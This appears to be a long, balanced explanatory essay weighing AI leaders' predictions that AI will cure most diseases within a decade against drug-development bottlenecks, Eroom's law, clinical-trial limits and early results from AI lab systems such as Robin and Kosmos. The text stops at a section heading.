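# Will powerful AI cure most diseases and radically extend lifespan within a decade?

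## What the AI leaders predict, and the argument behind it

The heads of several AI companies predict that AI will let medicine cure most diseases, possibly within about a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in five to ten years, including a doubling of human lifespan. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has talked about the end of disease on a similar timescale. Sam Altman of OpenAI talks less specifically about curing cancer. Many drug researchers and economists think these timelines are far too short, because experiments on living things and trials in patients take years no matter how clever the researchers are.

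Part of the disagreement comes from the word "cure", which can mean that someone has discovered a treatment, that trials have proved it works and a regulator has approved it, or that most of the patients who need it are getting it. These events can be years apart, and forecasters often don't make clear which one they mean.

### How a drug reaches patients

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that plays a part in a disease. Researchers look for a compound that changes what the target does, adjust the compound's chemistry, and test it in cells and animals before testing it in people. Phase 1 trials test safety and dose, phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials test benefit and safety in large groups. The company then submits its results to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides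 whether the drug can be sold.

Developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years from start to finish, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, according to figures collected in OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). The FDA's review is a small part of that time and has shrunk from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Only 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval. An AI that speeds up only molecule design can therefore save a few years at the start. To save more, it has to raise the success rate or change the trials.

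### The forecasts, and when each clock starts

Hassabis made his best-known prediction in an April 2025 interview with *60 Minutes*. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* paraphrased him as believing that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, which would be around 2035. His specific claim was narrower. He said that designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut that to months or even weeks. That claim covers only drug discovery, and a designed drug still has to go through all three phases of trials.

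A year later, Hassabis was more definite about AI than about medicine. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) around 2030, give or take a year. He said his teams are trying to solve all disease, but gave no date in that remark. He also spoke of "one day" getting drug discovery down to weeks. In a clip included in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode critical of such promises, he hopes that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". The clip is undated, so it can't show whether he has backed away from the ten-year timeline.

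Amodei's forecast, set out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is the most detailed. It is also the easiest to misquote, because his five to ten years start when "powerful AI" exists, not when the essay was published. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

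In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he strongly believed it was a year or two away. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI systems to improve predictably with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That would put the start of his forecast period in mid-2027 or mid-2028 and its end somewhere between 2032 and 2038. So even on his own assumptions, the "decade" in popular versions of the claim may not be quite long enough. If powerful AI arrives late, the forecast period shifts too, which makes the forecast hard to fault before powerful AI exists.

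Altman's claims are looser. In September 2025 he wrote that if AI stayed on its trajectory, "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". (Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.) Transformer, a publication covering AI, later quoted this line and replied that AI data centres worldwide already draw an estimated 30 gigawatts, yet cancer has not been cured. This is a bit unfair, since that total covers every use of AI and Altman was imagining 10 gigawatts working on one problem. But he gave no reason for the number, and he wrote about discovering a cure without mentioning trials.

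OpenAI's life-sciences paper, from April 2026, is much more cautious than the company's chief executive and gives no date for any cure. It argues that biomedicine has split into more than 20 specialised fields whose members can barely understand each other's work, and that an AI trained on all of them can translate between them. OpenAI estimates that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced life-sciences work. Roughly three quarters of them use it to search and compare the literature, which is useful but still far from curing cancer.

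### Amodei's argument for a compressed century

Of the three men, Amodei has made the fullest case in public, so it deserves a closer look.

He begins by rejecting two extremes. He does not think superior intelligence would transform the world in days, because someone still has to build the hardware and run the experiments. He also does not think that missing data and slow institutions would leave such an AI with little to add. To find the middle he borrows from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. Amodei lists what that something might be:

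- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another
- missing data, which no amount of reasoning replaces
- complexity, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

He thinks scarce data, slow experiments and biological complexity will limit progress in biology first, and human constraints will limit it later, when trials begin. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment.

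He describes a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work. It chooses the question, designs the experiment, and has laboratory robots or people carry it out, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. It also invents new instruments and methods. This is his reply to biologists, who have often told him that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or make it better. Whether such a system could produce good data would depend on how well it can run a laboratory.

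Amodei's argument centres on major discoveries in biology, which are usually tools for measuring living systems or changing them precisely. He estimates that there is about one a year and that these few discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. In five to ten years it would then make 50 to 100 of them, as many as human scientists would make in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

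If major discoveries came ten times as fast but the other half of progress kept its old pace, total progress would be about 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress at the old rate instead of 100. Amodei avoids this conclusion by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. That may be true of research, but it is less obviously true of the slow work of testing treatments in people.

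Why ten times? Amodei offers three reasons for thinking that scarce talent is what holds these discoveries back:

- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which looks like skill. If long experiments or blind search were the obstacle, he would expect the successes to be more scattered.
- Many of them could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.
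- They often come from scrappy side projects and not from huge, well-funded programmes, which suggests that ingenuity counts for more than money.

He argues that if progress is limited by a shortage of capable minds, adding a few million more should help enormously. He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so many teams could work on them at once, and he cites DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold as proof of principle in one narrow area.

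These are reasonable observations, but they come from a handful of famous successes, and each can be explained another way. The same people may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money, staff and good students. The scientific community delayed mRNA vaccines, which Amodei also cites, by not supporting the work, and more intelligence fixes that only if funders listen to it. A list of cheap projects that worked doesn't show how many others failed. The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says himself.

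He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, a caution his critics sometimes overlook. Suppose a line of research needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting six months. It takes five years whether one team works on it or a million copies of an AI do. More copies can run thousands of such lines at once, which can add up to a great deal of progress, but they can't make any single line much shorter. To fit 100 years of progress into one, nearly everything would have to work the first time, including the animal experiments and the design of new microscopes.

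The argument so far covers only discovery. To explain how discoveries would reach patients, Amodei adds that trials go much faster when a drug works very well, and that medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally get used once they exist. His prediction depends heavily on faster trials. At today's median of 8.3 years in clinical development, a drug that entered Phase 1 in the third year of powerful AI would win approval in the twelfth, after the period his prediction covers.

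### What he expects for each disease

Amodei says his list of predictions is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. It is still more specific than anything Hassabis or Altman has offered, and it includes exceptions that other people often leave out when they repeat it.

| Condition | Prediction | Exceptions and conditions he states |
|---|---|---|
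| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving germs, such as drug-resistant hospital strains; eradication everywhere depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Likely the hardest disease to eliminate fully; some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it; a safer successor to CRISPR cures most people who already have it | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may hold out longest |
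| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means once scientists understand the cause | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | None specific, but he does not promise cures |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in brain structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder |
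| Ageing | A doubled lifespan, to about 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the five to ten years |

The forecast for heart disease and diabetes is weaker than the slogan about curing most diseases, but the forecast for cancer is bolder. Amodei reasons that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century and AI only has to speed it up. At that rate, however, a century of progress would cut the death rate by about 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Compressing a century of the current trend would therefore be an astonishing achievement but still fall short of the 95% in his forecast. He suggests that faster progress could come from drugs that catch tumours very early and treatments tailored to the genome of each patient's cancer.

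The cancer figures are also about deaths and new cases, so they describe the last of the three events, when patients have already benefited. The argument from major discoveries supports the first event.

### Hassabis's route through specialised models

Hassabis is also working towards AGI, but for medicine he wants more systems like AlphaFold, each built for one hard scientific problem, and relies less on an all-purpose virtual biologist.

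AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Over some 50 years, structural biologists had worked out by experiment the shapes of about 150,000 of the roughly 200 million known proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on that public collection, and the model could then predict a shape in seconds. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he had seen protein structure prediction as a root problem, one that would open up many others, and that it had a clear objective. The problem also had unusually good data, and Transformer fairly objects that nothing comparable exists for cancer.

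Besides a protein's shape, a drug designer needs to know whether a molecule will stick to the protein, what else in the body it will affect, and how the body will break it down. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent Alphabet spun out of DeepMind, is trying to build several more models as good as AlphaFold and join them into one system. According to McDowell, Hassabis hopes the system will cut drug discovery from years to months, and its cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. At that cost, he argues, the company could afford to develop treatments for diseases of poor countries without needing a return.

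In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind. His main stated reason, in the letters Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), was to have time for the big picture as AGI approaches. His second was "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic, which he still leads. Some of the coverage made the change sound like a move into medicine, and it partly was, since Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he would spend more time at Isomorphic.

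### How AI safety writers responded

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, mostly did not criticize Amodei's claims about biology, and some think his predictions are too modest.

*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes that charge. It argues that returns to intelligence stay large well past the human level, and that a mind far beyond ours could get around bottlenecks that look fundamental to us. Its reasoning is that people already differ widely in intelligence and brains run on very limited hardware, so there is no clear reason for the useful range to stop near genius. Several readers replied that millions of tireless geniuses already count as superintelligence by the usual definitions, and that Amodei just expects real-world obstacles to slow progress more than the post does. One of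 them quoted an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that supports this reading, in which Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and said of problems in biology that "at some level, you just have to try things".

The two sides disagree about how many experiments a very capable mind would need. One commenter thought that such an AI could learn much more than we do from the data we already have. Another pointed out that you can't work out what a dog is from the laws of physics, however well you know them, so somebody has to go and look. I find the second point stronger for medicine, where so many of the facts are accidents of evolution, but it doesn't settle how much looking is enough. If the post is right, Amodei's window is too long, and the drug researchers are even further off.

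Others objected to the essay's assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, called it "mostly good" in *AI #86*, but only as an account of what powerful AI could do if we had years of relative normality and had solved control and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend). Amodei is open about describing a world in which everything goes right, and in January 2026 he published a second long essay about what could go wrong. His "five to ten years" therefore depends on that condition and is not his overall forecast, but most people who quote the number leave the condition out.

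One complaint is that the promise of cures has become a reason to rush AI development. Tristan Harris, who hosts the Center for Humane Technology podcast, says it is one of the most common arguments he hears from people racing to build superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a rigorous version of the argument in a recent paper, where he compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", given that about 170,000 people die every day. When he counts only the interests of people now alive, he finds that developing it early is often better than waiting, in some of his cases even at a 95% risk of catastrophe.

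The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's argument abhorrent. He objects that it leaves out future generations and assumes that people care mainly about their own wellbeing and survival, when most would refuse such a gamble if asked. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He also faults Amodei for pressing ahead without that consent, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. Amodei's record is more mixed than this criticism suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release, though he has not proposed waiting for the world's consent.

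Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. In a statement that Transformer quoted, she said she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting lets society approach AI more carefully, and she accepted that she might lose her fertility as a result.

She might not have to wait. Hassabis said at Stanford that, if he could have chosen, scientists would have built AGI slowly in a shared research institute like CERN, perhaps ten years later than it will now arrive, while specialised systems such as AlphaFold kept producing medical benefits. If that is feasible, the case for haste is much weaker. But a delay would lead to more deaths if, as Amodei believes, the large gains require AGI.

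Both men accept that the industry has promised more than it has produced. At Stanford, Hassabis said the field had to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer". In August 2026, with no AI-discovered drug yet on the market, Amodei wrote that the line about curing cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

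## Why drug researchers and economists expect slower progress

Most sceptics in drug research use AI and like it. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, hoped that a year of heavy investment would bring better drugs faster, but was "highly doubtful" that AI would cure most diseases in the next ten years. These critics think medicine lacks things that intelligence can't supply by itself, though they disagree about which shortage matters most. They don't usually claim that AI will stop improving.

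### Facts that nobody has yet

Derek Lowe has worked as a drug chemist for more than 35 years, writes the blog In the Pipeline, and is a director at Novartis, though he speaks only for himself. On the podcast The Chain (2025), he ranked the questions a drug chemist faces by difficulty. The easiest is which molecule to make next and how to make it, followed by how potent and selective it has to be. Knowing whether the team has picked the right target for the disease is much harder, and knowing whether it should be working on that disease at all is harder still.

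AI helps mostly with the easier items on this list, and Lowe thinks most of the failures come from the harder ones. By his figure, about 85% of drugs fail in clinical trials. Some are toxic, but many fail because researchers don't know enough about the biology of the disease and choose the wrong target. His example is Alzheimer's, where nobody knows the cause.

Lowe thinks even a very clever AI could not find the answers in what scientists have already published. He proposes a "conservation of knowledge", in which rearranging existing texts may draw attention to a forgotten fact but creates no new ones. Much of the existing data is also poor. In theory, an AI could learn from the organic chemistry literature how to make any molecule, but Lowe says that literature is so disorganised and biased that chemists may have to repeat much of the work under controlled conditions. There is barely any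 data on some of the newest drugs, such as protein degraders. These two-ended molecules bring a harmful protein to the cell's disposal system, and small changes to the link between the two ends have large effects that chemists struggle to predict.

Lowe once had a similar argument with Andy Grove of Intel, who wanted drug companies to learn from the speed of the chip industry. Lowe answered that biology evolved over billions of years and wasn't built by people from rules they understood (Kazimi, 2026, *Evolving Drug Discovery*). *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem* (Hudson, 2026) opens with an estimate from Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, that "10% to 15% of human biology" is known so far. That is a guess, since nobody can measure the total, but Lilly is investing heavily in AI and has no obvious reason to understate the technology's prospects.

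The best reply to Lowe is Amodei's virtual biologist, which would run new experiments, including on the targets Lowe worries about, and could redo the unreliable chemistry. This answers most of the objection about existing texts. It is less convincing on targets, because researchers often learn only in phase 2 trials that a target was wrong. Before then, more experiments help only to the extent that cells and mice resemble people.

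Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, makes the narrower argument that these models learn patterns from their training data and become unreliable on problems that differ from it. He thinks real discovery will therefore need hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit rules. Lowe was harsher in 2025, when he said that newer language models were mainly getting better at producing convincing nonsense.

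There is now strong evidence against the broad version of this view, that AI can't discover anything. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, and a new proof is new knowledge, even though it comes entirely from reasoning about things mathematicians already knew. These results are much weaker evidence against Lowe's claim that biology's missing facts have to come from experiments. Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof follows from its premises and a computer can check it, whereas the cause of Alzheimer's may not follow from anything now in the literature, and no program can check a guess about it.

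### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist and investment analyst who now runs a small biotech company, starts with the record of earlier research tools. In 2012 he and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, developing a drug becomes about 100 times as expensive over sixty years. They named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

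Over the same period, the tools got much better. According to *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, chemists learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to need less than a thousandth of the labour. Yet drug candidates were more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s. Anyone who expects AI to transform the industry has to explain why it will succeed when these inventions didn't.

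Scannell went back over his four original causes in an interview with Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, and still thinks they are broadly right for the years up to 2010:

- **Better than the Beatles.** A new drug has to beat all the old ones, most of which are now cheap generics, so research moves towards harder diseases.
- **The cautious regulator.** Each drug scandal tightens the rules, and they rarely loosen again. Scannell would now rename this one, because he thinks regulators reflect what society wants, and few people would go back to the way researchers treated patients in 1950.
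- **Throw money at it.** Companies flush with past profits answered problems by adding staff and budget.
- **Basic research and brute force.** Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would improve a drug's chances in people.

AI does little about the first two. It could make the first one worse, since every good new drug raises the standard for the next, though patients would still benefit from the better drugs.

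The decline stopped around 2010, and drugs per billion dollars have stayed roughly flat since. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, cites research that credits the increase in approvals partly to better choices. Companies moved towards rare diseases with simple genetic causes, which they can reproduce fairly accurately in the laboratory, and became more willing to drop projects when the evidence was unfavourable.

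Scannell's later work centres on the predictive validity of laboratory tests, which is the correlation between the scores a test gives to drug candidates and the benefit those candidates would bring in people. A test with a correlation of 0 is useless, and one with a correlation of 1 ranks every candidate correctly.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and benefits both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the correlation between score and benefit is r, a candidate with a score of y has an expected benefit of r × y. The winner's expected benefit is therefore r times the highest score expected among N candidates. That top score rises slowly, from 3.85 with 10,000 candidates to 4.86 with a million.

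| Candidates tested | Correlation with benefit in people | Expected benefit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 2.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 2.31 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing 30 times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley's full model has several stages and calculates how likely a candidate that passes is to be good. In that model, the same improvement can help as much as testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes 100 times as many.

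The gains also multiply from stage to stage. Suppose that one candidate in about 10,000 is good, and that three successive stages each pass half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. Each stage then improves the odds tenfold, and the survivors include one good candidate for every ten bad ones. If each stage passes 4% of the bad ones instead, the final odds nearly double, to about one good candidate for every five bad ones. Few laboratories would notice the difference between 5% and 4%. Scannell and colleagues estimate that telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with any confidence would take hundreds of samples.

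They find the same pattern in the history of antibiotics. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals, which was more productive than screening about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Scannell also suspects that good models fall out of use because they succeed. The animal tests for stomach acid led to drugs so effective that researchers no longer needed the tests, while poor cancer models stayed in use for decades because the disease remained.

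The strongest answer to Scannell is that AI could perhaps build better models. The history of hepatitis C drugs supports this. Direct-acting drugs against the virus were impractical to develop until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cell cultures. An AI that produced such advances for many diseases would address the bottleneck Scannell describes. Drug Target Review argues that companies can already raise predictive validity, and points to Vertex and Regeneron, which favour diseases with strong genetic evidence from people. Scannell himself is enthusiastic about a few AI companies that take the biology seriously, some of which he advises. He is scathing about those that choose whichever model is easiest to automate, because feeding an AI data from such models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

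This answer has two problems. The first is that researchers can measure a model's validity only against results in people, and they have those results only for the few candidates that reached trials. A laboratory can run drugs that failed in old trials through a new model to see whether it would have predicted their failure, but if a disease has no successful drugs, there is little to compare the failures with. The second problem is money. Oncologists told Scannell that they knew their models were poor, but that once they published early trial data, competitors could pursue the same target without having paid for a better model.

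This is partly why Scannell calls AI in drug research a "sociotechnical" problem. The Apollo programme was a technical problem that engineers could solve with enough money, whereas refrigeration changed how people eat only after businesses, regulators and shops had changed too. He borrows a comparison with American factories, which adopted electric motors quickly but at first just put one big motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many "AI-native" biotech companies are still at the one-big-motor stage, and he calls the wildest forecasts "preposterous". He also says nobody knows what drug research will look like after a similar reorganisation, so the comparison is a poor guide to how long the change will take. AI systems might do some of the reorganising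 themselves.

### One slow step in a chain

Even with a perfect laboratory model, drugs would still need trials. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4.5 years for discovery and laboratory work and 7.5 years for trials and review. If AI made the first part instant, the drug would still take 7.5 years, so development would be only 1.6 times as fast. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a weak-link problem.

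People in the industry give similar numbers. Kazimi, who runs the drug-discovery company Nimbus, says discovery takes up about the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, but that nobody can use an algorithm to skip safety trials in people.

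Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. He told Patel in 2024 that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, but not because too few people know how to supply it. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and that a drug that once took 20 years might take ten, but would still have to go through trials and regulators at the end. Patel objected that a farmer in 2000 BC could have listed bottlenecks too, and would have been wrong about the Industrial Revolution. Cowen replied that he would have told the farmer it was going to take a long time, and they would have agreed.

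However, the weak-link calculation is about one drug. Thousands of drugs can go through trials at the same time, so if AI produced ten times as many good ones, patients might eventually get ten times as many. Each would still take the same 7.5 years, so this revolution in medicine would start late.

The trial system may not be able to handle that many. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled over the past decade while approvals have stayed at about 50 a year. The company's strategy depends on clinical development being the bottleneck, so it has a reason to stress this. The comparison is also a little early, because most drugs that entered trials five years ago would not have reached approval yet. But Scannell describes something similar in cancer research, where high prices have attracted so much money that many candidates are aimed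 at the same few targets, and the failure rate has arguably gone up.

Amodei replies that very good drugs get through trials faster. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* concedes that trials might become a "formality" for a drug that is almost certain to work, but points out that recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes time no matter how good the drug is.

Cowen, one of the best-known economists on the sceptical side, still expects AI to bring large medical gains. In the spring of 2025 he told Topol, in *Tyler Cowen*, that over the next 40 years people working with AI would "beat back essentially every malady that kills people", and that a child born now might live to 97 or more. He was 63 and didn't expect to live to see this, though some of his friends in AI told him he would. He and Amodei differ by a few decades on when disease will be beaten, and by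 about 50 years on how long people will live.

Cowen says he reached his view by trusting AI experts about AI, and people who study the spread of technology about how fast it spreads. That rule is sensible, but those people have studied technologies like electricity and the printing press, which couldn't help overcome the obstacles to their own adoption, as AI might.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research accounts for a smaller share of growth than people assume. They also argued that a researcher's job includes so much practical work that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too. They therefore expected AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work on a vast scale. Both left soon afterwards to help found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate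 work, so they now have a stake in being right.

Their argument is about economic value, which is a poor measure of health. A drug that gave retired people ten more healthy years might barely raise GDP. If AI and robots come to handle most ordinary work, they could also staff laboratories, drug factories and trial sites, which would ease some of the bottlenecks that Cowen and Scannell describe.

### The precedent of the Human Genome Project

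President Bill Clinton made a similar promise in June 2000, when he announced the first draft of the human genome. He said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years after that.

Ten years later, Nicholas Wade's New York Times article *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (2010) cited, among other examples, a study of 101 genetic variants that earlier research had linked to heart disease. The study followed 19,000 women for 12 years and found that the variants didn't help predict who would develop the disease, and that asking about family history worked better.

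The benefits began to arrive, mostly after people had stopped waiting for them. Regeneron built a large genetics centre that had sequenced the protein-coding genes of a million people by early 2020. According to *We've promised to cure all disease for decades*, a blog post by someone who worked there, the centre has given the company more than 40 new drug targets and treatment programmes. The post calls it an unqualified success, which seems fair for discovery, though much work remains between finding a target and having a cure.

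Sickle-cell disease shows how long it can take for a genetic discovery to lead to a treatment that reaches patients. In 2007 and 2008, searches across the genome linked a gene called BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin, a form of the blood protein that can stand in for the faulty adult one. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, which uses CRISPR to turn that gene down in blood stem cells. It costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States, and most of the millions of people with the disease, many of them in Africa, have no prospect of getting it soon.

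The genome project is an imperfect comparison for AI, because it identified genes but left human researchers to work out what they do. Powerful AI, if it arrives, would help with that work. For Casgevy, laboratory work, including the invention of CRISPR gene editing, took about ten of the 15 years between the discovery and the approval, and trials took the other five. Amodei expects AI to shorten the laboratory work.

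## What AI has delivered in laboratories and clinical trials

Laboratory work is also where AI should show results first, because nobody has to wait for patients. Two linked organisations in San Francisco, the nonprofit FutureHouse and its commercial spinout Edison Scientific, have published unusually detailed accounts of their attempts to automate this work. They call their systems "AI scientists", which slightly overstates what the systems do, since people still do the experiments.

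### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse's Robin coordinates three AI agents, two that search the literature and one that analyses data. After a user names a disease, Robin reads about it, lists possible mechanisms and ways to test them in cells, and ranks these proposals by having a language model compare them in pairs. It then proposes and ranks drugs in the same way. People run the experiments and upload the results, which Robin analyses before it suggests the next round.

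Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used an AI system of the same name to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to swallow debris, which they do less well in people with the disease. It reviewed about 400 papers and suggested 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested the top five and found one that worked in cultured cells. A second round of ten produced a better one, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. A small team built Robin, did this work and submitted the paper in two and a half months, according to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*.

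How well ripasudil works is less clear. It increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both results favour the drug, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to fund a trial. The experiment also measured uptake of fluorescent beads, because the researchers didn't have the retinal debris that Robin had proposed using.

By the time Nature published the work in May 2026, the team had added tests in cells taken directly from human tissue and a second candidate, KL001, which nobody has ever given to a person. Such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026). The idea behind the first hit came partly from a single paper that Robin's search had turned up. Lowe's "conservation of knowledge" allows for this, but the result suggests that forgotten facts may be worth more than he implies. In The Scientist's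 *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse conceded that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the move with which DeepMind's AlphaGo program surprised Go experts in 2016.

Kosmos, which Edison released in November 2025, works on a larger scale but does less of the scientific process. A scientist supplies a dataset and a question, and Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. Its agents record what they learn in a shared, structured summary, which the makers call a world model, and Kosmos uses it to choose up to ten new tasks for each cycle. The summary keeps about 200 separate agent runs working on the same question. An average Kosmos run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, and every statement in the final reports links to a paper or a piece of code.

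*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents seven findings. Three reproduce results human scientists had already reached, and four add something new. In the most medically interesting one, the AI examined gene activity in ageing mouse brains, concentrating on the neurons where Alzheimer's damage first appears. It found that these neurons gradually lose enzymes that keep a chemical "eat me" signal off their surface, which might lead the brain's immune cells to destroy the neurons. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second mouse dataset and a similar one in data from people with Alzheimer's. These are correlations, and laboratory tests were still under way in November 2025.

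To check accuracy more broadly, the team asked experts to verify 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The experts supported 79.4% of them. They confirmed 85.5% of the statements about data and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) of those that interpreted the two together. Discoveries would usually be among these interpretive statements, so the overall figure overstates how reliable Kosmos is at making them.

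Edison also says that one Kosmos run does about six months of a scientist's work, which is the average guess of seven scientists who used it. A second estimate of about 707 hours, or four months, allows 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, but a good scientist would never read 1,500 papers to answer one question. The better evidence is that Kosmos, in a single run, reproduced findings that had each taken people about four months. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) acknowledge in *Kosmos* that the system often pursues statistically significant but irrelevant results, and does so more as runs get longer.

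A speaker from the two organisations said on a Milken Institute panel (2026) that their systems had generated 15,000 novel findings in six months. If a fifth of those were wrong, as in the Kosmos test, about 3,000 would be false. Mitchener and colleagues say there is no reliable automated way to tell which claims are accurate, new and important. People have to do that, so faster discovery leaves more findings waiting for review.

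Sam Rodriques, who runs both organisations, wants cures for all diseases by mid-century and expects "exponentially increasing rates of scientific discoveries", as he and Andrew White wrote in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (2025). But when asked in Hard Fork's *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025) about curing all or most diseases within a decade or two, he said "a decade is crazy", because of trials, and that 30 years was very plausible. He has underestimated AI before. In *Announcing Edison Scientific* (2025), he and White recalled expecting to need ten years to build even a semi-autonomous AI scientist, but they had one after two. But his objection to the ten-year forecast doesn't depend on how good AI gets, and he has a commercial reason to promise more.

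### Anthropic's enzyme search

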